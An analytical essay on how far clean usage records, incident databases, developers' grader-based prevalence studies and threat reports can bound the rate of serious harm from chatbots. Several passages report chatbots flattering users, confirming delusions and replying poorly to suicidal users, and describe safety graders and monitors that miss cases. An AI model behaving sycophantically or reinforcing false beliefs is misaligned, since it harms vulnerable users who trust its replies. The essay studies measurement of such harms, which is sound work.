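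Suppose one kind of catastrophe can happen only when a user asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen, and one conversation in a million includes such a request. Then only 60,000 of the 60 billion conversations in the worked example are relevant. The ceiling for those conversations is 3/60,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one catastrophe in 20,000 conversations. That is a million times higher than the ceiling for conversations in general, and the other conversations do not lower it.

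Dilution doesn't change the total number of catastrophes as long as the usage mix stays the same, since 60,000 conversations at one in 20,000 still come to three. But if the mix changed so that ten times as many people asked about pathogens, the clean record would be compatible with 30 catastrophes in the next 60 days, even though the overall number of conversations would barely change. A company might also build a service for biology laboratories on the same model, with 10,000 pathogen conversations a day and no others. At the ceiling rate, that service would contribute to a catastrophe every other day.

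*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* states a general problem for laboratory tests that also applies to records of use. If harmful cases are almost absent from the old use but make up nearly all of the new use, a clean record from the old use places no limit on the new harm rate. Anyone relying on that record has to argue separately that the two kinds of use are alike.

The mix of real uses changes over time. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI data showing that practical advice now leads with 28.1% of requests, while coding help has fallen to 4.6%. If a harm could arise only from coding help, and conversations divide among uses as requests do, about 2.8 billion conversations in the worked example would be relevant. The ceiling would be one in 920 million, which is 22 times the figure for all conversations but still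 very low. The correction for dilution is therefore minor when a harm is tied to a common use, but overwhelming when the use is very rare.

All of this requires knowing which conversations are dangerous, and nobody can count the conversations that could trigger a danger nobody has thought of. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) instead limit the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. Their method derives from the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to an unrecorded species. The estimator divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen, because many single sightings suggest that many species remain unseen.

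Their result partly supports the argument from heavy use. They prove that, for a fixed usage mix, the chance of meeting a new kind of failure never rises as observation continues and eventually shrinks towards zero. But they warn that no amount of observation is certain to reveal every kind of failure. The guarantee covers only future sessions drawn from the mix the developer had in mind, so new users with new purposes could still meet failures that did not arise in billions of earlier conversations.

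### Conversations that count for less than their number

Treating 60 billion conversations as 60 billion trials assumes that each one is an independent test, which isn't true of repeated conversations with the same person. If that person is in good health and asks only about gardening, the fiftieth safe conversation adds very little evidence beyond the first. The same is true of repeated prompts, such as a template that a company's software sends a million times a day.

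Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry about as much information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of observations, m is the average number of observations in a cluster (such as one user's conversations or the answers to one prompt), and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. Every observation counts in full if ρ is 0, while each cluster counts as a single observation if ρ is 1.

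*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts, or 2,400 in all. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, so the effective sample size was 2,400 / (1 + 19 × 0.258), or about 407.

Repeating the same prompt soon adds little evidence. In one experiment, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten judgments of the same item by a model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgments. The effective number of independent observations from a single item can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeated judgments. If ρ is 0.5, a billion repeats of one prompt are worth at most two independent observations.

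Repeating a prompt can still expose failures that a few tries miss. Broadwater put about 90 prompts to four models, first three times each and then 100 times each. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after the longer run. The repeats provided little evidence about other prompts, though.

In the worked example, 1.2 billion users have an average of 50 conversations each. Nobody has measured ρ for catastrophes, but if it were 0.1, the divisor would be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the 60 billion conversations would count as about 10 billion. The ceiling would rise from one in 20 billion to roughly one in 3.4 billion. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be the number of users. These adjusted ceilings are approximate, but raising the ceiling is correct because clustering always makes a clean record more likely for a given harm rate. The correction barely weakens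 the claim that harm is rarer than one in a million conversations.

A fault that reaches all users at once does far more damage. Everyone who talks to a chatbot on a given day may be talking to the same model behind the same safeguards, so the whole service can behave as one cluster. Suppose that in any 60 days there is a one in 20 chance that a fault makes the chatbot give dangerous medical advice to everyone who asks, gravely harming 10,000 people. That averages 500 people every 60 days, or one in 120 million conversations, which is more than 160 times the ceiling of one in 20 billion. Yet 95% of such periods would pass without anyone being hurt.

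For faults like this, days in service are a better measure of exposure than conversations, as with the robotaxis that stopped all over Wuhan. Sixty days without such a fault give an upper bound of about 5% on its daily probability, at 95% confidence, no matter how many conversations took place. If the fault could arrive only with a new release, each release counts as one trial. Two releases without the fault give an upper bound of 78% per release, because (1 − 0.78)² is about 0.05.

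The calculation does not cover deliberate attackers, because they search for a conversation that works and then repeat it. Jones and colleagues likewise limit their forecasts of misuse to attackers who do not adapt. The calculation also does not cover a harm that could happen only once, because any record available beforehand would show no instance of it.

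## How many serious harms would be noticed and traced to the AI?

The ceilings so far hold only if someone notices every serious harm and traces it to the system that contributed to it. This condition is nearly met for vehicles. On 9 November 2026 an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody on board was hurt, but the city still published the time of the accident to the minute. Within days the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI, listed it.

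Harm that follows a private conversation leaves much less evidence and can take a long time to appear. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on the safety of chatbots for mental health, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. A survey in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of such harms. The median length of use was 12 months in the 64 reports that gave one.

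Delay alone weakens a clean record. If a harm always takes 30 days to appear, a 60-day record can only show cases caused in its first 30 days, so the exposure halves and the ceiling doubles. If the harm takes 90 days, a 60-day record contains no information about it.

### From a harm to a count

Before a harm can count against a model, somebody has to notice it and link it to the AI. Making that link usually depends on someone having seen the messages. In March 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of correspondence with a chatbot called Eliza. According to Wikipedia, his widow shared the chat logs with the media. If he had lived alone or deleted the chats, there might have been no evidence connecting his death to a chatbot. Doctors can miss the link too. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, warns that a chatbot may have given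 a patient new ideas about themselves without the clinician knowing.

Someone who traces a harm to the AI also has to report it before others can learn of it. The public knows about Adam Raine because his parents sued OpenAI, but another family might find similar messages and tell nobody.

Confirmation is even rarer. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete data on the type of evidence used, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents. Companies seldom provide confirmation either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, notes very few official responses from developers and deployers.

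Finally, someone has to identify the model version involved. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) found 28 patients whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. The notes mentioned ChatGPT in 15 of these cases. The researchers' best clue to the version was the date. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but OpenAI has released many other models since then.

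### The adjusted ceiling

The detection probability, s, is the chance that a serious harm is noticed and linked to the AI system. When using a public count of harms, s also has to include the chance that the harm is reported there. For example, if people noticed half of all serious harms, linked a fifth of those to the AI and reported a tenth of the linked ones, s would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%.

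If p is the chance that a conversation leads to a serious harm, the chance that it leads to a recorded one is ps. The calculation behind the rule of three then becomes

(1 − ps)^n = 0.05,

which gives an upper confidence bound on p of about 3/(n × s). With s at 1%, the bound is 300/n. A record with no known harms is then compatible with 300 actual harms over the next equal period, of which only three on average would come to light.

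| Detection probability | Actual harms compatible with a clean record, next equal period |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

Heavy use can make up for poor detection in estimating the rate of serious harm per conversation. Showing that such harm is rarer than one in a million conversations takes three million conversations with no detected harm if every harm would be noticed and traced to the AI, and 300 million if only 1% would be (s = 1%). A chatbot with a billion conversations a day reaches 300 million in about seven hours. But more conversations per day don't lower the ceiling on the yearly number of harms. After sixty days with no detected harm, that ceiling is 18 a year with perfect detection and about 1,800 with s at 1%.

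The value of s depends on the harm. Nobody would overlook an event that killed thousands of people, so s for catastrophes is surely far above 1%. It could still be well below 100%, because investigators might never learn that an attacker had used a chatbot. If they found the link half the time, the ceiling on catastrophes would rise from 18 to 36 a year. The value of s could be very low for suicides, accidental poisonings and psychotic episodes, which happen every day for other reasons.

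### What if nobody knows the detection probability?

Usually nobody knows s, the fraction of serious harms that would be noticed and traced to the AI. A record with no reported serious harms then limits only the product ps, where p is the rate of serious harm per conversation. A low product could mean that serious harm is rare or that almost nobody detects it, and more conversations without a reported harm don't help to tell which. If s could be arbitrarily close to zero, the record sets no useful limit on p.

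It is tempting to put an average guess into the formula, but that gives a ceiling that is too low. Suppose s is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, which suggests a ceiling of 30 harms. To check this, let N be the expected number of actual harms. The chance of recording none of them is

½e^(−0.01N) + ½e^(−0.19N).

If there were N = 30 serious harms, the probability of a clean record would be about 37%, so a clean record would be unremarkable. The probability doesn't fall to 5% until N reaches 230. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the possibility that detection is poor, because a clean record would be very unlikely with so many harms if detection were good.

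A safer approach is to use the lowest value of s that the evidence can't rule out. If someone could show that at least one harm in 20 comes to light, the ceiling would be 60. But showing this takes a separate investigation that looks for harms without waiting for reports, then checks how many the usual channels had caught.

### How much a mature system misses

Drug safety researchers have often measured the share of harms that go unreported. Most countries invite doctors and others to report suspected side effects to a central body. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared those reports with a more intensive search, such as a review of patients' records. In the median study, 94% of the side effects found by intensive search had never reached the reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from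 82% to 98%.

A miss rate of 94% means s is 6%, which would raise the rule of three's ceiling from three harms to 50. In studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median miss rate was somewhat lower, at 85%, which would give a ceiling of 20. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still call under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary systems.

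The 6% figure can't simply be applied to chatbots. Detection might be worse, because a patient's file lists the drugs they take but rarely mentions the chatbots they talk to. It might also be better for deaths, since reporters are far more interested in a teenager's death after months with a chatbot than in another bad reaction to an antibiotic. But the drug studies do show that a system with trained staff and decades of practice can still miss most of the harms it is meant to detect.

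### What incident databases count

AI has nothing as established as those systems. The best-known substitute is the AI Incident Database, which collects submissions from the public and cases its editors find in the news. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts this with American aviation, where the law requires companies to report accidents. AI had no such requirement when the database began, though some laws now require certain reports, so the document describes the database's contents as "public incidents", meaning those that attracted press or research coverage.

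The incident database's entry numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, and they have been rising faster. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new entry numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database had grown by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024.

This growth doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous. The number of recorded harms equals exposure times harm rate times detection probability, so an increase in any of the three will raise it. Exposure has certainly grown with the number of users. The editors' choices also affect the count. Reports of faked election videos led Atherton to search Kosovo's local press for older cases, and at least 15 of the 148 new entries came from there. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

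Most of the entries are also not serious harms in the sense used here. The 148 include fake celebrity adverts, invented legal citations and a robot that crashed into a bus shelter. Only 11 are in the group covering chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. At least eight of those 11 concern events from July 2025 or earlier. These eight entered the database ten months or more after the events, and none of them were in it at the start of 2026.

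The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a much larger count from a monitor that gathers incidents and hazards automatically from the news. It listed about 19,565 in early December 2026, up from about 18,935 around 10 November. The tenfold gap between the two databases is mostly due to differences in what they count. In one OECD entry, an AI-generated assessment classed an "unverified and anonymous" account of job losses as an incident. According to the monitor's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which can happen even while the total rises. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) provides a third count, but it uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it doesn't independently confirm that database's totals.

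Press attention comes in bursts. Chung and colleagues searched for articles from November 2022 onwards, but all 71 they included appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Google's ranking of news results may explain part of this, but lawsuits against OpenAI were also drawing attention to deaths linked to chatbots at the time. A similar death in 2023 would have been less likely to appear in any count.

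### Did the chatbot cause it?

Counts can also be too high, because they can include the coincidental tragedies that Masley warned about. Estimating the number of coincidences requires a background rate, which is how often the harm would happen if chatbots had no effect.

Suicide shows how many deaths could follow chatbot use without being caused by it. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes a study that reported 35,529 suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 in the period after a national crisis line opened in July 2022. If half of those people had used chatbots, nearly 18,000 would have died after chatbot use even if chatbots had contributed to none of the deaths. Half is a reasonable guess for young people today, since *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which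 more than 60% used chatbots.

National totals are a poor way to detect deaths caused by chatbots. A count of 35,529 varies by chance by about 370 in either direction (1.96 times its square root), so if chatbots had caused 300 of the deaths, the total would look normal even to someone who knew exactly how many to expect. Nobody knows that number. The study's model predicted 39,901 deaths, about 4,400 more than occurred, and Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* cautions that the crisis line alone may not explain the drop. A rise or fall in the total therefore doesn't show whether chatbots caused any deaths.

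The background rate of psychosis is also changing. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) reports that in Ontario, new diagnoses of psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023, a period almost entirely before ChatGPT's release.

Comparing heavy users with other people addresses the question more directly, but the results so far are hard to interpret. In a survey of 20,847 American adults, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but this may be because depressed people turn to chatbots more. Among Chinese university students, *Beyond Frequency* found no link between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms, after adjusting for other differences. Students who used it for company had slightly more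 symptoms, and those who used it to look things up had slightly fewer. Neither survey measured serious harm as defined here.

Health records do include serious cases. Bergson and colleagues searched notes written at a large American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026 for words related to AI. They kept patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes by hand. They found 28 cases, or 0.013% of the 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. The reviewers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

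That 0.013% includes only patients whose clinician wrote down a harmful use of AI, so the true share could be far higher. Bergson and colleagues list this kind of bias among their limitations and say that their design cannot establish causation. In Denmark, Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search of psychiatric records, in which notes of possible harm became more common over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told NR Times that part of the increase was probably due to greater awareness among the staff writing the notes, which would mean that s was rising.

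Even complete records may not settle whether to attribute a harm to the AI. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. Such a case can meet the definition of serious harm, which requires only that the AI contributed, but two careful reviewers could still count the same record differently.

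### Cautious mathematics on coarse records

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that making the calculation pessimistic can fail to solve these problems. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A detailed record gives the type of each failure, while a coarse record gives only the number of failures.

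They use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a partly stated prior belief and gives the most pessimistic conclusion that the belief and the record allow. Their assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor fails no more than about once in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below a chosen limit. If there are no failures, the detailed and coarse records require the same number of decisions to reach that confidence.

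After a single failure, the detailed and coarse records give different results. If the monitor makes a mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor using the detailed record needs about ten trillion more clean decisions to get back to 95% confidence. With the coarse record, about a thousandth as many appears to be enough. If the assessor starts with a weaker belief, one that allows for one type of failure being almost impossible, then with the detailed record they never regain the lost confidence, no matter how many clean decisions follow.

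A pessimist can assume that a reliable monitor would almost never miss a danger and that nearly all its rare failures would be needless interventions. Under that assumption, one missed danger is overwhelming evidence that this monitor is unreliable. Someone who knows only that some failure occurred can't draw that conclusion and regains confidence too easily. Salako and Muhammad address this by repeating the calculation for every mix of failure types consistent with the record and keeping the worst result.

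Their coarse records omit the types of failure, but the number of failures is correct. Chatbot records often lack both the types and a correct count. An entry for a suicide after chatbot use may not show whether the chatbot encouraged it, failed to point the user to help or had no part in it. A developer that logs the death as one incident and waits for a long run without another could regain its confidence much too soon, even with a method designed to be cautious.

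## What do developers' analyses of real conversations say about harm rates?

Companies that run chatbots have access to the conversations, so they can look for signs of harm before it reaches the news. Some now search large samples and publish prevalence estimates, which estimate the share of conversations, messages or users that show a given behaviour. The serious harms of concern are mostly suicide and psychosis, but these studies nearly always count something that comes before the harm.

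### How a conversation becomes a percentage

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced its tool for analyzing real conversations in *Clio* (2024) and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. A researcher draws a random sample of conversations and writes a list of questions, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. A model reads each conversation and answers the questions. Software tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups the free-text ones by similarity, and a model writes a short description of each group.

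Several steps exist only to remove identities. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from the tool's output, describes two. The model that reads the chats is instructed to leave out personal details, and another model scores each group's description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. Anthropic also drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see the descriptions and counts but not the conversations.

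A model that labels conversations in this way is called a grader. People check how far to trust it by labeling a smaller set of conversations themselves and comparing the answers. The grader's labels depend heavily on how the researcher words the question. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a grader asked to name a problem in every conversation will always name one, however small. Researchers can avoid this by letting it answer "nothing notable".

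### Rare messages, many people

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company posted in October of that year.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

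In the suicide figures, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them was at least 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", while Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people were sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Both descriptions fit the data. The two groups total about 2.4 million people a week, or somewhat fewer because some users belong to both.

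The share of messages is lower than the share of users because people in trouble also ask ChatGPT about recipes and homework. The two are related by

share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per flagged user ÷ messages per average user).

In mid-2025 the average user sent about 25 messages a week. The share of messages flagged for emotional attachment is a fifth of the share of users flagged for it, so a flagged user sent about five such messages in the week on average. For psychosis or mania, the same calculation gives between three and four messages, but because the 0.01% figure is rounded, the true number could be anywhere from about two to six.

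The share of messages is the better guide to how often the model has to handle a dangerous situation, but estimating how many people are at risk requires the share of users, which depends on the period measured. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, that is consistent with a yearly share anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week.

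OpenAI has not updated these shares in later posts on the subject. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million in February. If the old share still held, 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning then, and 1.8 million would show them now that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That is a relative gain on tests designed to be hard, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails in real use.

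### Conversations that may cloud a user's judgement

In Anthropic's largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer service Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. They call this disempowerment potential.

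A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, leaving 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe". About 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the total including those discarded, had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. A severe case might be one where the model confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

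The overall rate depends heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, so a chatbot that behaved the same way but had fewer programmers among its users would have a higher overall rate.

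Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. These figures come closer to measuring harm than OpenAI's, though most of the cases would be much less serious than death or grave injury.

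A later study shows how much a harm rate depends on the denominator. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, leaving about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, someone asked what to do in their own life. Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or flatter, in 9% of these guidance conversations, with rates of 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. As a share of all 639,000 conversations, sycophantic guidance comes to only about 0.5%. The filter also gives every user equal weight, so heavy users count for less than they would in a plain sample of conversations.

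### When most of the alarms are false

All these shares are small, so they are very sensitive to grader errors. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, and a developer runs a grader over ten million conversations. The grader catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 1,000 | 900 |
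| Behaviour absent | 9,999,000 | 9,999 |

Only 900 of the 10,899 flagged conversations, about 8%, are real cases. The developer would report a share of 0.109%, eleven times the true share, even though the grader labelled 99.9% of conversations correctly. OpenAI explains this problem in a footnote, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for such a disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

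It is possible to correct for this. Let t be the true share, r the fraction of real cases that the grader catches (its recall), and f the fraction of other conversations that it wrongly flags. The reported share q contains both kinds:

q = rt + f(1 − t).

Rearranging gives

t = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or one in 10,000.

The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f changes the result a lot. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.9 conversations per 1,000 instead of one, the same reported share would imply twice as many real cases. At 1.1 per 1,000, the formula would give a share below zero. The square-root rule that applies to car crashes also applies here, so measuring f to within 10% takes about 384 false alarms. People would have to read around 384,000 ordinary conversations to find that many.

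Reading a sample of the flagged conversations is much cheaper. A random 1,000 of them would include about 83 real cases, so the grader's precision, the fraction of its flags that are right, is about 8.3%. The true share is then

t = q × precision / r,

which again gives one in 10,000, this time with a margin of about 20% either way from the limited sample.

Recall is harder to measure because the 100 cases that the grader missed are among nearly ten million unflagged conversations. Someone reading those at random would find, on average, one missed case in every 100,000. OpenAI has said that its systems have failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was.

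*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and checked a grader against human labels. The grader caught 78% of the conversations in which people were mainly expressing themselves, but only 35% of its flags for this category were right. It therefore flagged more than twice as many conversations as it should have (0.78 / 0.35 ≈ 2.2). The mistakes arose because many people mixed a personal disclosure with a practical request.

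The checks behind the large studies are too small to show whether the reported harm rates are accurate. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's ratings with a human labeller's on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The two agreed exactly on 74% of the 350 ratings and were within one level on 96%. That is decent agreement, but if the grader wrongly rated reality distortion as severe in 1% of the conversations that reached it, those false alarms would account for nearly all of the 0.076%. A grader with that error rate would have a 60% chance of producing no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations.

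The study also has errors that lower its estimate. In a separate test, the small model that screened conversations discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If it did the same in the main sample, the 0.076% rate should be about 0.086%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates, and their 95% confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for the grader's mistakes.

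OpenAI's post gives no error rates for the graders used to estimate its shares. Clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether the model's replies were desirable, not whether users were in danger. If a grader wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, those errors could account for the entire 0.01% of messages flagged for psychosis or mania.

False alarms can distort the share of users flagged even more than the share of messages. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and one flagged message is enough to flag its sender. These errors add 0.001 percentage points to the share of messages. With 25 messages per person, they add as much as 0.025 points to the share of users, over a third of the published 0.07%.

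### What happened to the person afterwards?

Even a perfect grader would measure only what is in the conversation. OpenAI's 0.15% describes the state users were in, and many of those users would have been suicidal even if ChatGPT had never existed. The 9% in Anthropic's guidance study describes bad replies, which people may have ignored. Calculating a harm rate from either figure would require knowing how often vulnerable people receive bad replies and how often those replies change what happens next.

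In OpenAI's automated tests, its updated GPT-5 model scored 91% for compliance with the desired behaviour in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people and conclude that 108,000 of them received a poor reply each week. OpenAI also estimates that the update cut poor replies about suicide and self-harm in real traffic by 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so the fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

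Transcripts sometimes record an outcome, as when users told Claude that they regretted sending a message. Sharma and colleagues consider their counts of such cases a likely lower bound, because people may never return to describe what happened. This problem is worst for deaths, since someone who dies sends no further messages. The tool also examines each conversation separately, but OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only across several conversations.

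Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance from Claude. Researchers would learn about broken relationships and bad financial decisions this way, but not about deaths. To study deaths, they would have to link consenting users' conversations to hospital records and death registers, then compare people who received good and bad replies. That comparison could be biased, because the people in the worst state may also have the conversations that models handle worst. One solution is to release an update gradually and choose at random who gets it first.

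Such a study would need to be very large. Suppose one in 1,000 users with signs of suicidal planning goes to hospital after self-harm within a month, and an older model raises that to 1.2 in 1,000. The study would need about 430,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Only a company with hundreds of millions of users could find that many such users. The same records would also help to measure the detection probability.

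### Can anyone check the developers?

An obvious objection to all these figures is that the companies whose products are in question produce them and choose what to count. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that fewer than 2% of teenage users spend over three straight hours with the chatbot. Time spent is a poor measure of danger, and the average of under 15 minutes a day does not measure what happens to the teenagers in that 2%.

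Companies also decide which traffic to include. Sharma and colleagues studied only Claude.ai conversations and screened out those with malicious users, whose activities developers report separately.

The usual defense of relying on developers' analyses is that nobody else has the data, which is largely true. Outside researchers can use public collections such as WildChat, but these contain more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic. They can also test products themselves, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with more than 4,000 prompts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, and no alert reached the parents. This is good evidence of a broken safeguard, but it can't show how many real teenagers have encountered the failure.

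Anthropic has partly addressed the objection by letting outside researchers choose some of the questions. In a pilot described in August (Anthropic, 2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Their agreements let them publish findings even if they were inconvenient for Anthropic. However, the pilot excluded business and API customers.

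The pilot did much less to make the labels checkable. The outside teams never saw a raw conversation, which Anthropic admits makes grader errors "hard to catch". Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. Errors can also overstate harm. Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

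An imperfect measure can still be useful if a company repeats it. If the grader and its error rates stay the same, subtracting one reported share from another cancels most of the false alarms. The percentage change in the reported share would still be misleading. In the example with ten million conversations, halving the real cases would lower the reported share by only about 4%.

Comparisons over time therefore require the same grader, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones. Sharma and colleagues applied one set of graders to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. But they couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, the users, or the kinds of people who leave ratings.

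Regulators may be able to see more than researchers can. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several American states had subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating user safety. An independent auditor could run a less intrusive check by writing conversations with known labels, mixing them into a developer's sample and counting the grader's mistakes. With enough realistic examples, this would give estimates of r and f without anyone reading real users' messages.

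## Can threat reports show how often AI is misused?

Sharma and colleagues left malicious users out of their analysis of Claude conversations, but developers publish threat reports on those they have found and stopped. The misuse in these reports is deliberate, but most of it falls short of serious harm as defined here, and large data thefts come closest.

### What the reports contain

A typical case describes who the developer thinks the users were, what they wanted from the model and what resulted. In nearly every case, the developer banned the accounts.

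Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a hacker whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

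OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes two covert influence campaigns, one Iranian and one Russian. The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles under invented names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools. It includes what Google considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack, as Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

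All three companies try to judge how serious the misuse was, but they measure different things. Anthropic estimates "uplift", meaning how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it. It looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but nobody can observe what the same people would have done without Claude.

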